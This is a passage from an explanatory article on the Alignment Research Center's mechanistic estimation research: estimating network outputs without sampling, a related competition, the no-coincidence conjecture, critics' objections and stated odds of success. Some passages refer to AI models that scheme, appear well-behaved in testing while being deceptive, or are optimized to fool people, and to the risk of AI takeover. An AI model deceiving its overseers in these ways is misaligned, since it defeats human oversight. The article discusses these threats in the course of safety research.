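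G doesn't have to verify π. Suppose T tries many random networks and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by luck. E can observe and report this selection, but has no short way to prove that the network's average output is unusually high. Neyman considers a version in which G must be able to verify π, but that version would allow G to run for up to |θ| times as long, which he doesn't expect to be practical.

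### Half-spaces and other random products

The first problem that ARC solved under the new standard was to estimate, given k random directions in n-dimensional space, the probability that another random direction has a nonnegative dot product with all of them. Each of the k directions rules out half of the space, so this probability is the fraction of the space that lies in the intersection of k half-spaces. It is also the probability that every neuron is active in a one-layer network with ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero.

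The algorithm starts with the constant function 1 and, for each half-space in turn, multiplies by a function that is 1 inside the half-space and 0 outside. After each multiplication, it replaces the result with the closest polynomial of degree d, and at the end it calculates the final polynomial's average exactly. To compete with sampling, the algorithm has to use the largest integer d for which nᵈ ≤ 1/ε². With n = 100 and the time for a million samples, d is 3, because 100³ is a million. Ordinary regression would take time proportional to 1/ε⁴ to find these polynomials, but ARC found a way to do it in roughly 1/ε² by writing them in terms of Hermite polynomials, a standard family.

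The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) extends the approach to other averages of products of random functions. After each multiplication, the estimator keeps the information most useful for predicting the final average, given what is known about the distribution of the remaining factors. On half-spaces and on counting the solutions of random 3SAT problems, ARC's methods roughly match or beat sampling, up to logarithmic factors. They are further behind on permanents of random matrices of zeros and ones.

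Neyman's 2025 post listed permanents of random matrices with entries of 1 and −1 among the solved problems. The 2026 post points out that this case is trivial. The terms of the permanent are uncorrelated, so an estimator can calculate as many as it has time for and count the rest as zero, as in the Liouville example. None of these problems has learned parameters, so none needs an explanation π. In 2025 ARC had no solution for half-spaces chosen by a learning algorithm.

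### Wide random networks

ARC's main result for neural networks concerns MLPs with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Neyman announced an algorithm and a proof sketch in 2025. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues gave full proofs and experiments in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). They thank Neyman for work that helped inspire the project.

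Their method, cumulant propagation, is a more accurate form of an algorithm from ARC's 2022 paper. Cumulants are statistics that describe a probability distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure correlations among three or more variables and are all zero for a normal distribution. The algorithm works as follows:

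1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs, which are known exactly.
2. Calculate how multiplying by the layer's weight matrix changes them, which has a simple exact formula.
3. Approximate the activation function by a polynomial and use it to estimate the cumulants of the layer's outputs, keeping the most important terms up to some order K.
4. Repeat for each layer, then return the estimated means of the final outputs.

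The algorithm never runs an input through the network. For networks of fixed depth, its squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the width n increases. Sampling takes time O(n²/ε²) to reach a squared error of O(ε²). Wu and colleagues prove that their fastest version takes O(n/ε²), so the speedup grows in proportion to the width. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions and a target squared error ε² no larger than about 1/n². The algorithm needs special treatment of cumulants in which a neuron appears more than once. When Wu and colleagues removed this and a related correction, the error no longer fell as the network became wider.

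Their experiments used ReLU networks of width 256 and measured computation in FLOPs (individual arithmetic operations). They found the true averages using 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) samples.

| Hidden layers | Fastest versions compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | better by a factor of about 1,000 |
| 4 | better by a factor of about 10 to 100 |
| 8 | worse once K reaches 4 |

Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that with four hidden layers, the best algorithms beat sampling at budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases using less than a hundredth of the FLOPs for the same error. However, they often took longer to run, which the paper attributes to ARC not having seriously tried to optimize them for hardware.

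Cumulant propagation also did well on rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated how often a neuron in the last hidden layer exceeds a threshold, using about as many FLOPs as 5,695 samples would take. With that many samples, random sampling is worse than guessing zero for probabilities below about 1 in 5,695. Cumulant propagation had a relative error of under 30% at probabilities 100 times lower, and it beat every other method they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower. These results are much more encouraging than those from ARC's earlier experiments on language models, where importance sampling worked best, but random networks with normally distributed inputs are a far easier case.

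Wu and colleagues also used the estimates for training. They distilled a random network of width 16 into one of width 8 by adjusting the smaller network to reduce the estimated difference between them. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest the lower efficiency may be because their methods have good guarantees only for random networks, and the smaller network stops being random during training.

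### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In 2026, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd launched a competition to find better methods, starting with a warm-up round scheduled to open on May 28. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) says that ARC's methods break down as networks get deeper, and that ARC was very confident they could be improved. Each entry was a program that received the weights of a random ReLU network and estimated the average output of each neuron in the last layer, within a fixed FLOP budget. Entrants could use any method, including sampling, although ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic. AIcrowd scored entries by their mean squared error, which it reduced by up to half for entries that used less of the budget.

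| Round | Width | Hidden layers | FLOPs per network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 3.4 × 10¹⁰ |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 2.72 × 10¹¹ |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 2.2 × 10¹² |

AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a participant's survey of the published entries, gives some reasons. One entrant found that the gain from ARC's third-order method fell from a factor of 46 with 4 layers to an unstable 1.3 with 32. The fourth-order method ran out of memory on a machine with 122 gigabytes. Errors in the estimated means pass from layer to layer without shrinking, so they accumulate over the 32 layers.

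Methods that track only means and covariances stopped improving at an error of about 9 × 10⁻⁷, however much computation they used. The published entry with the lowest error, about 2.2 × 10⁻⁷, used a quick calculation to identify neurons that are almost always on or almost always off, then concentrated its samples on the others. Another entrant corrected a sampling method with mechanistic estimates from the sixth layer, which reduced its error by a factor of 2.39. In the published entries, then, mechanistic calculations were most useful as an aid to sampling. The leading entries had errors of a few times 10⁻⁹, but when the survey appeared in August, their creators hadn't explained how they worked.

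Phase 1 shows that the known methods handle depth badly, but it doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, which allows for constant factors and for estimators that nobody has found yet. The organizers made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower so that cumulant propagation would be more competitive. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the method's error, relative to the variance, is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. L/n was 1/8 in Phase 1 but 1/64 in Phase 2, the same as in their successful experiments with four layers. A win for a mechanistic method in Phase 2 would therefore leave open whether such methods can match sampling when depth grows along with width. Phase 2 had $100,000 in prizes. Submissions closed on October 17, 2026, and the winners were due to be announced on November 15.

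### A failed attempt to make the principle formal

ARC also tried to replace the informal word "mechanistic" with a condition that a computer could check. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026), which Neyman coauthored, describes the outcome. Neyman and his coauthors had conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always does strictly better than sampling, even if only by a logarithmic factor. The squared error of sampling after N runs is proportional to 1/N, so adding up the errors for N = 1, 2, 3 and so on gives a total that grows without limit. The conjectured estimator's total would be finite. If such estimators always existed, researchers might have found mechanistic ones just by searching for estimators with a finite total, a task well suited to AI systems.

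ARC found estimators with a finite sum for several problems, including random formulas similar to 3SAT. About six months into the work, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a closely related conjecture. ARC verified the counterexample in the proof-checking language Lean, so the main conjecture is very likely false. Even if it were true, having a finite sum would not be a perfect substitute for being "mechanistic", because some methods that use evenly spread samples instead of random ones also have a finite sum.

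Hilton and colleagues say the counterexample only slightly lowers their confidence in the matching sampling principle, which doesn't require an estimator to beat sampling. But the counterexample does make them less hopeful of finding a simple formal substitute for the principle. The project took about a person-year, and they call it a strategic mistake, mainly because they could have predicted that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem.

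### Trained and recurrent networks

ARC's complete results for neural networks all concern random weights. In 2025, Neyman described ARC's most substantial work on trained weights as a partial solution for networks with one very wide hidden layer, where the first layer of weights is random and only the second is trained. Cumulant propagation isn't expected to work here because training can make the high-order cumulants the largest, so dropping them could ruin the estimate.

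Neyman and his colleagues instead approximate the network, up to its final activation function, by a polynomial in the inputs. An infinite sum involving the polynomial's coefficients gives the cumulants they need. When the hidden layer is wide enough, the explanation π has room for all the coefficients that matter, and the researchers believe an algorithm could learn these alongside training. They can approximate the sum by brute force if the hidden layer is huge compared with the input, but they still need a more efficient method for other cases. Neyman acknowledges that even a full solution would cover a fairly narrow setting.

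ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, since every network starts with random weights. The inductive step would update an explanation after each step of training, perhaps by identifying which high-order cumulants have become important. In June 2026, Winer wrote that ARC didn't yet fully understand any nontrivial problem in which an explanation has to identify structure. He added that it would be "a huge red flag" if ARC kept failing to find good toy examples.

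Recurrent networks are expected to be much harder than MLPs even when their weights are random. They apply the same weights repeatedly and can in principle compute anything a computer program can. Neyman therefore thinks interesting structure is far more likely to arise by chance in a random recurrent network than in a random MLP. With no explanation to rely on, an estimator would probably have to search for this structure itself. He thinks solving this case could be major progress toward the full principle, because a trained network might be equivalent to a shorter program with no further structure to find. A method that works for typical random programs might then work for the trained network too.

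## Whether explanations exist and can be found

In *returning to arc*, Christiano says that ARC's plan depends mainly on two bets: that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, and that it is tractable to find good explanations for how neural networks behave. Networks trained on real data are harder to explain, because some of their behavior depends on facts about the world that nobody could deduce from their weights.

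### Gowers's principle

The first bet resembles an idea of the mathematician Timothy Gowers. Mathematicians believe, without proof, that every digit appears equally often in π. Gowers suggests this is because any deviation would be an outrageous coincidence, and that such coincidences in mathematics always have a reason. If 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, somebody should be able to explain the excess in a way that makes it unsurprising.

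The reason doesn't have to be a proof. In the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), Neyman mentions that primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a sense, more common than those that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians understand this pattern heuristically, but when he wrote, the only proof assumed strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

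A trained network also has a surprising property, a loss far lower than a random network's. ARC's intuition was that this must have an explanation. Neyman found that some researchers shared this intuition and others didn't, and that such an informal claim was hard to argue about. He therefore published a formal version, which ARC had worked out in 2023.

### The conjecture about reversible circuits

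A reversible circuit never gives two inputs the same output, so its input can always be recovered. Take a circuit C with 3n input bits and 3n output bits, and let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros has an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If C were a random permutation, each of them would have an output ending in n zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ, roughly independently of the others. The chance that none of them does is then

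(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 20, about a trillion inputs end in 20 zeros, and about a million of them should have outputs that do too. The chance that none does is roughly 1 in 10^455,000. Neyman suggests drawing random circuits with n² layers of three-bit gates. For n = 20 there are fewer than 10^70,000 of these, so luck alone would be very unlikely to produce even one with the property. Yet some circuits do have it, such as one that flips every bit and so turns the final zeros into ones. ARC believes every circuit with the property has some such structure.

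The computational no-coincidence conjecture says that a program can check for this structure if it gets a hint. The program is a verifier V, which receives the circuit C and an advice string π, and must run in polynomial time (at most some fixed power of the circuit's size). V has to meet two conditions:

- whenever P(C) is true, some π of polynomial length makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

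The 99% allows for mistakes, which Neyman thinks are inevitable. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and thoroughly scrambles the other 2n. Then only 2ⁿ settings of the scrambled bits matter, and the chance of having the property rises to (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2ⁿ), or about 37%. V must accept the circuits of this kind that have the property. If the untouched bits are the only structure the advice string can point out, V will also accept the 63% that don't. The advice string is therefore a heuristic argument that P(C) may well be true, which is weaker than a proof.

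ARC chose reversible circuits after simpler settings failed. It first considered circuits with a single output bit that is always 1. V could recognize most of these without any advice by running a few inputs. Many natural kinds of deep random circuit also give the same output on almost every input.

### Why the conjecture says 99%

If V could never make a mistake, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a program can check quickly, and in coNP if every "no" answer does. For example, an input that makes a circuit output 1 certifies that the circuit can output 1. Nobody knows a general way to write a short certificate that no such input exists.

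Neyman connects this problem to P by turning an ordinary circuit B with n input bits into a reversible circuit that takes three n-bit strings x, y and z. The new circuit leaves all three strings unchanged if B(x) = 1, and flips every bit of z if B(x) = 0. If z is all zeros, the output ends in n zeros exactly when B(x) = 1, so the new circuit has property P exactly when B never outputs 1. (Neyman's footnote reverses this, apparently by mistake.) An infallible V would provide the missing certificates.

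ARC's researchers don't believe that NP = coNP. They think 99% is a much weaker requirement because nearly all random circuits look random, so V can accept anything with suspicious structure and still be right often enough. In comments on the conjecture, Neyman calls the 99% figure a "kind-of lazy" choice that keeps the statement "spicy", and says many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. He suspects it would still hold if 99% were replaced by all but an exponentially small share of circuits.

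Glauber De Bona's *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows one way to raise the figure. The method translates the question "did V accept this circuit by mistake?" into a second circuit, then runs V on that circuit too. Circuits with property P pass both tests. If a fixed share of the mistakes fail the second test, repeating the process makes mistakes as rare as desired, though the computing time grows. De Bona has to assume the translation doesn't make every mistake look structured. Hilton found the stronger conjecture plausible too, but De Bona is inclined to think even the original is false.

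### Reasons for belief and doubt

ARC has little direct evidence. Neyman reports that in experiments with small reversible circuits, the ones with property P had obvious structure. For large circuits, he relies mostly on Gowers's intuition.

The estimate of e^(−2ⁿ) also depends on treating random reversible circuits as random permutations. Gowers conjectured that no efficient test can tell the two apart if the circuits are deep enough, but *On the pseudorandomness of simple quantum processes* (2026) describes the conjecture as wide open, since a proof would imply P ≠ NP. Hilton says ARC would have to abandon its own conjecture if the property turned out not to be rare. He considers this very unlikely, because rarity is a much weaker claim than Gowers's.

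A proof or disproof of ARC's conjecture is unlikely to come soon. De Bona points out that a disproof would imply P ≠ NP. Neyman thinks that if the conjecture is true, it probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because they can't rule out that some circuit has the property by luck. He thinks it is more realistic to find a particular V that probably works. He writes that a refutation might cause ARC to lose faith that networks are explainable and move to a new research direction.

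Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, looked for a neural network version of the conjecture. They needed random networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent, and found that this depends on the activation function. In a very wide network, the correlation between the network's values on two inputs changes from layer to layer by a fixed formula. With depth, the correlation approaches zero if the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs, and settles at a positive value if the average isn't zero. Tanh therefore works, but ReLU needs its average, 1/√(2π), subtracted first.

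For these networks, they propose a property much like P: no input from a chosen set produces an output whose entries are all negative. They don't settle whether such networks always have a short explanation. They say that if the conjecture is true and somebody finds an accurate verifier, that would be evidence that rare behavior comes with detectable structure. If it is false, inscrutable circuits can be common, and we should expect to find them in AI models.

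Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, finds even Gowers's informal principle dubious. His most worrying example is the Hadamard conjecture, which says that for every multiple of 4 there is a square grid of 1s and −1s with that many rows, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. When he wrote in 2025, mathematicians overwhelmingly expected this to be true, but he and his colleagues couldn't find a simple argument for it. ARC therefore had to believe that the conjecture was false or that everyone had missed the reason, which Matolcsi considered an awkward basis for an alignment plan.

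Another critic, commenting on Neyman's post, argued that most mathematical truths are arbitrary, such as a small program stopping after exactly 100 steps. Hilton replied that ARC doesn't expect reasons for facts like these. Ten bits can specify any of 1,024 possibilities, so if each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by luck. The principle covers only coincidences too improbable to arise this way.

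Dmitry Vaintrob spent about three months at ARC and left convinced that its attempt to combine proofs with statistical reasoning made no sense. He partly changed his mind after Scott Aaronson, who coauthored the paper on wide networks, explained some of the basic ideas. A circuit might always output 0 because of a mathematical theorem, or it might output more 1s than 0s because its last layer has more OR gates than AND gates. (An OR of two random bits is 1 three-quarters of the time.) A full account of why circuits have surprising properties would need both kinds of reason. Vaintrob is now more optimistic about the program, but he still expects the most general form of the principle to be false or unprovable, partly because cryptography can hide the cause of a circuit's behavior from anyone without the key.

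### Finding explanations during training

Cryptography is also a reason for ARC to build explanations while a network trains, instead of looking for them afterward. In his 2026 post for the Alignment Research Center, Winer notes that most cryptographers believe indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This means scrambling a program so that no efficient observer can tell how the original worked, only what it outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, the original program would still be a short explanation, but nobody could find it from the weights.

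Someone who watched an obfuscated program being written would already know what it does, and ARC hopes to gain the same advantage by watching training. In one of Winer's examples, a model learns that certain chemicals improve refrigerators but destroy the ozone layer. If the explanation incorporates this fact as the model learns it, the estimator can account for it when estimating the risk of catastrophe. The obfuscation argument is a good reason to start explaining a model early in training, but it doesn't show that an efficient observer could make sense of each training step.

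Watching training from the start also poses a practical problem. Matolcsi asks what would happen if a company stopped training models from scratch and only continued training one it had made years earlier. He thought ARC's position was that this could make the plan unworkable, and that ARC might have to ask the company to start again. Even with access from the beginning, ARC would first have to explain how the model predicts text, in a form general enough to develop into an explanation of any skill the model learns later. Matolcsi finds this theoretically possible but daunting.

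Christiano draws hope from the history of mathematics. Mathematicians have found thousands of interesting phenomena by hand and have reliably explained them by hand too. Gradient descent, the usual training method, now finds much more complex phenomena, so perhaps it could also find their explanations. Christiano calls this a bold hypothesis about how the effort needed to explain something grows compared with the effort needed to find it.

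### Explanations as compression

Neyman outlines a possible form for these explanations in an appendix to ARC's 2025 post on competing with sampling. He calls a program efficiently compressible if a significantly shorter program can reconstruct it, in time proportional to its length, and then run it. If ARC had an estimator that needed no explanation for programs that aren't efficiently compressible, the explanation π for a compressible program could be a compressed version that can't be compressed further. The estimator would check that π reconstructs the program, then analyze π instead.

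The idea is that any structure capable of misleading the estimator should also make a shorter description possible. But a process running in parallel with training would still have to find that description. Neyman says it is "unclear" to him whether this process would have enough time, even when training has had enough time to produce a network with special structure. He still considers the approach promising enough to explore.

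Winer's example of AlphaZero, a program that learned board games without a training set, shows why the reconstruction has to be fast. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed completely specify its weights, but recovering them from this very short description would mean repeating the whole training run. Winer suggests that an explanation might need to be a series of descriptions, each longer than the last but quicker to run.

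He describes ARC's thinking on structure as half-baked, and blames this on the lack of a fully understood example. In the comments on *returning to arc*, Christiano says that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest networks as exhaustively as it wants. He would consider it a huge milestone to explain the models in AlgZoo, a collection of tiny networks, one with only 432 parameters, trained on tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list. Matolcsi would be extremely impressed by a method that could explain networks trained on several such tasks, but success on only one wouldn't necessarily change his view of the wider plan.

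### Facts learned from data

A language model writes "Obama" after "Barack" because the two words appeared together in its training text. In 2025 a commenter asked Neyman whether a compressed table of such facts could count as an explanation of a model's low loss. Neyman replied that ARC's best guess at an explanation was a model of the network's activations. This model would learn from the training data that "Obama" follows "Barack", just as the network does, and the fact would become part of the explanation. He added that the idea wasn't fully worked out and that he would answer some follow-up questions with "I don't know".

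Matolcsi thinks the program is most likely to fail because of these empirical regularities. If an explanation may include "Obama follows Barack" as a brute fact, it is unclear why it could not also include "the model behaves nicely when asked to." That would explain the model's good behavior in testing without showing whether the model was deceptive.

When Matolcsi was at ARC, the plan was to avoid drawing a line between the two by giving the search for explanations a limited computing budget and a score that ranked facts by how much they were worth explaining. Matolcsi doubted that anyone could write such a score. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but doesn't know that gravity causes both. If the score favored deeper explanations, the search might use up its budget rediscovering Newton's theory before it reached the model's deception. Limiting the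 search to what the model knew would require a definition of what a network knows, and Matolcsi wasn't sure that such a definition made sense.

One defender of ARC replied that a model already learns through ordinary training which facts to memorize and which to derive from others, without anyone specifying how. A score modeled on training might do the same for explanations. Matolcsi answered that training needs to capture only what helps a model perform well, whereas ARC needs its explanations to reveal scheming even when the scheming doesn't affect performance.

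ARC's answer changed in 2026. In a reply to Matolcsi's post, a writer who is apparently Christiano (he mentions being back at ARC) says that ARC now aims to explain everything in a purely computational system. ARC had once considered treating "a queen is worth nine pawns" as a brute fact. It now wants to derive how much losing a queen reduces a chess program's chance of winning against a particular opponent, more accurately than playing out a set of games would. It allows facts to be learned without an explanation only if they are about data from an unknown source.

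The new rule is to prefer the simplest basic facts that are enough to derive the model's performance. "Obama follows Barack" is simple and takes up a tiny part of the network. "This model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so it would be a very poor choice if simpler facts could account for the same behavior. According to the reply, ARC also no longer needs to limit its explanations, because a single explanation should now cover all the learned structure.

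Winer gives a separate reason for treating data differently from the model. Training has heavily optimized the model to look good to people, and perhaps to fool them. Barring deliberate data poisoning, nothing has optimized the world this way, so he considers it safe to learn about the world from samples. For example, if inputs follow a normal distribution with an unknown mean, an estimator can learn the mean from samples and then calculate the network's average output mechanistically.

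The new answer makes ARC's claim easier to test, because a failure on a purely computational task could no longer be attributed to brute facts about data. It does less to settle Matolcsi's objection, since nobody has tried the preference for simple facts on a real language model. The 2026 reply acknowledges that separating facts about the data from the model's own computation still takes substantial work, and that this isn't ARC's main focus. Matolcsi said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond in detail.

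### The stated odds

Neyman gives no odds of success in his 2025 posts for ARC or in his comments on them, but Christiano does in *returning to arc*. Christiano thinks it "very likely" that good explanations exist, but puts the chance that finding them is tractable at "less than 50-50". He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals are to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, including models trained on real-world data, and to produce estimates as good as ARC is aiming for, including for questions that sampling can't answer.

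Christiano sees the program as a backup. He guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods for aligning and controlling AI will fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Overall, he expects ARC's work over the next few years to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

Matolcsi puts the ambitious plan's chance of success at about zero, and reports that his colleagues at ARC usually said 10–20%. He admits that this may sound overconfident, but says that with so much at stake, he would have been obliged to keep working there if he had thought the chance was any higher. He still sees a decent chance that the research will produce a useful technique along the way.

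Christiano thinks that if the program is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.
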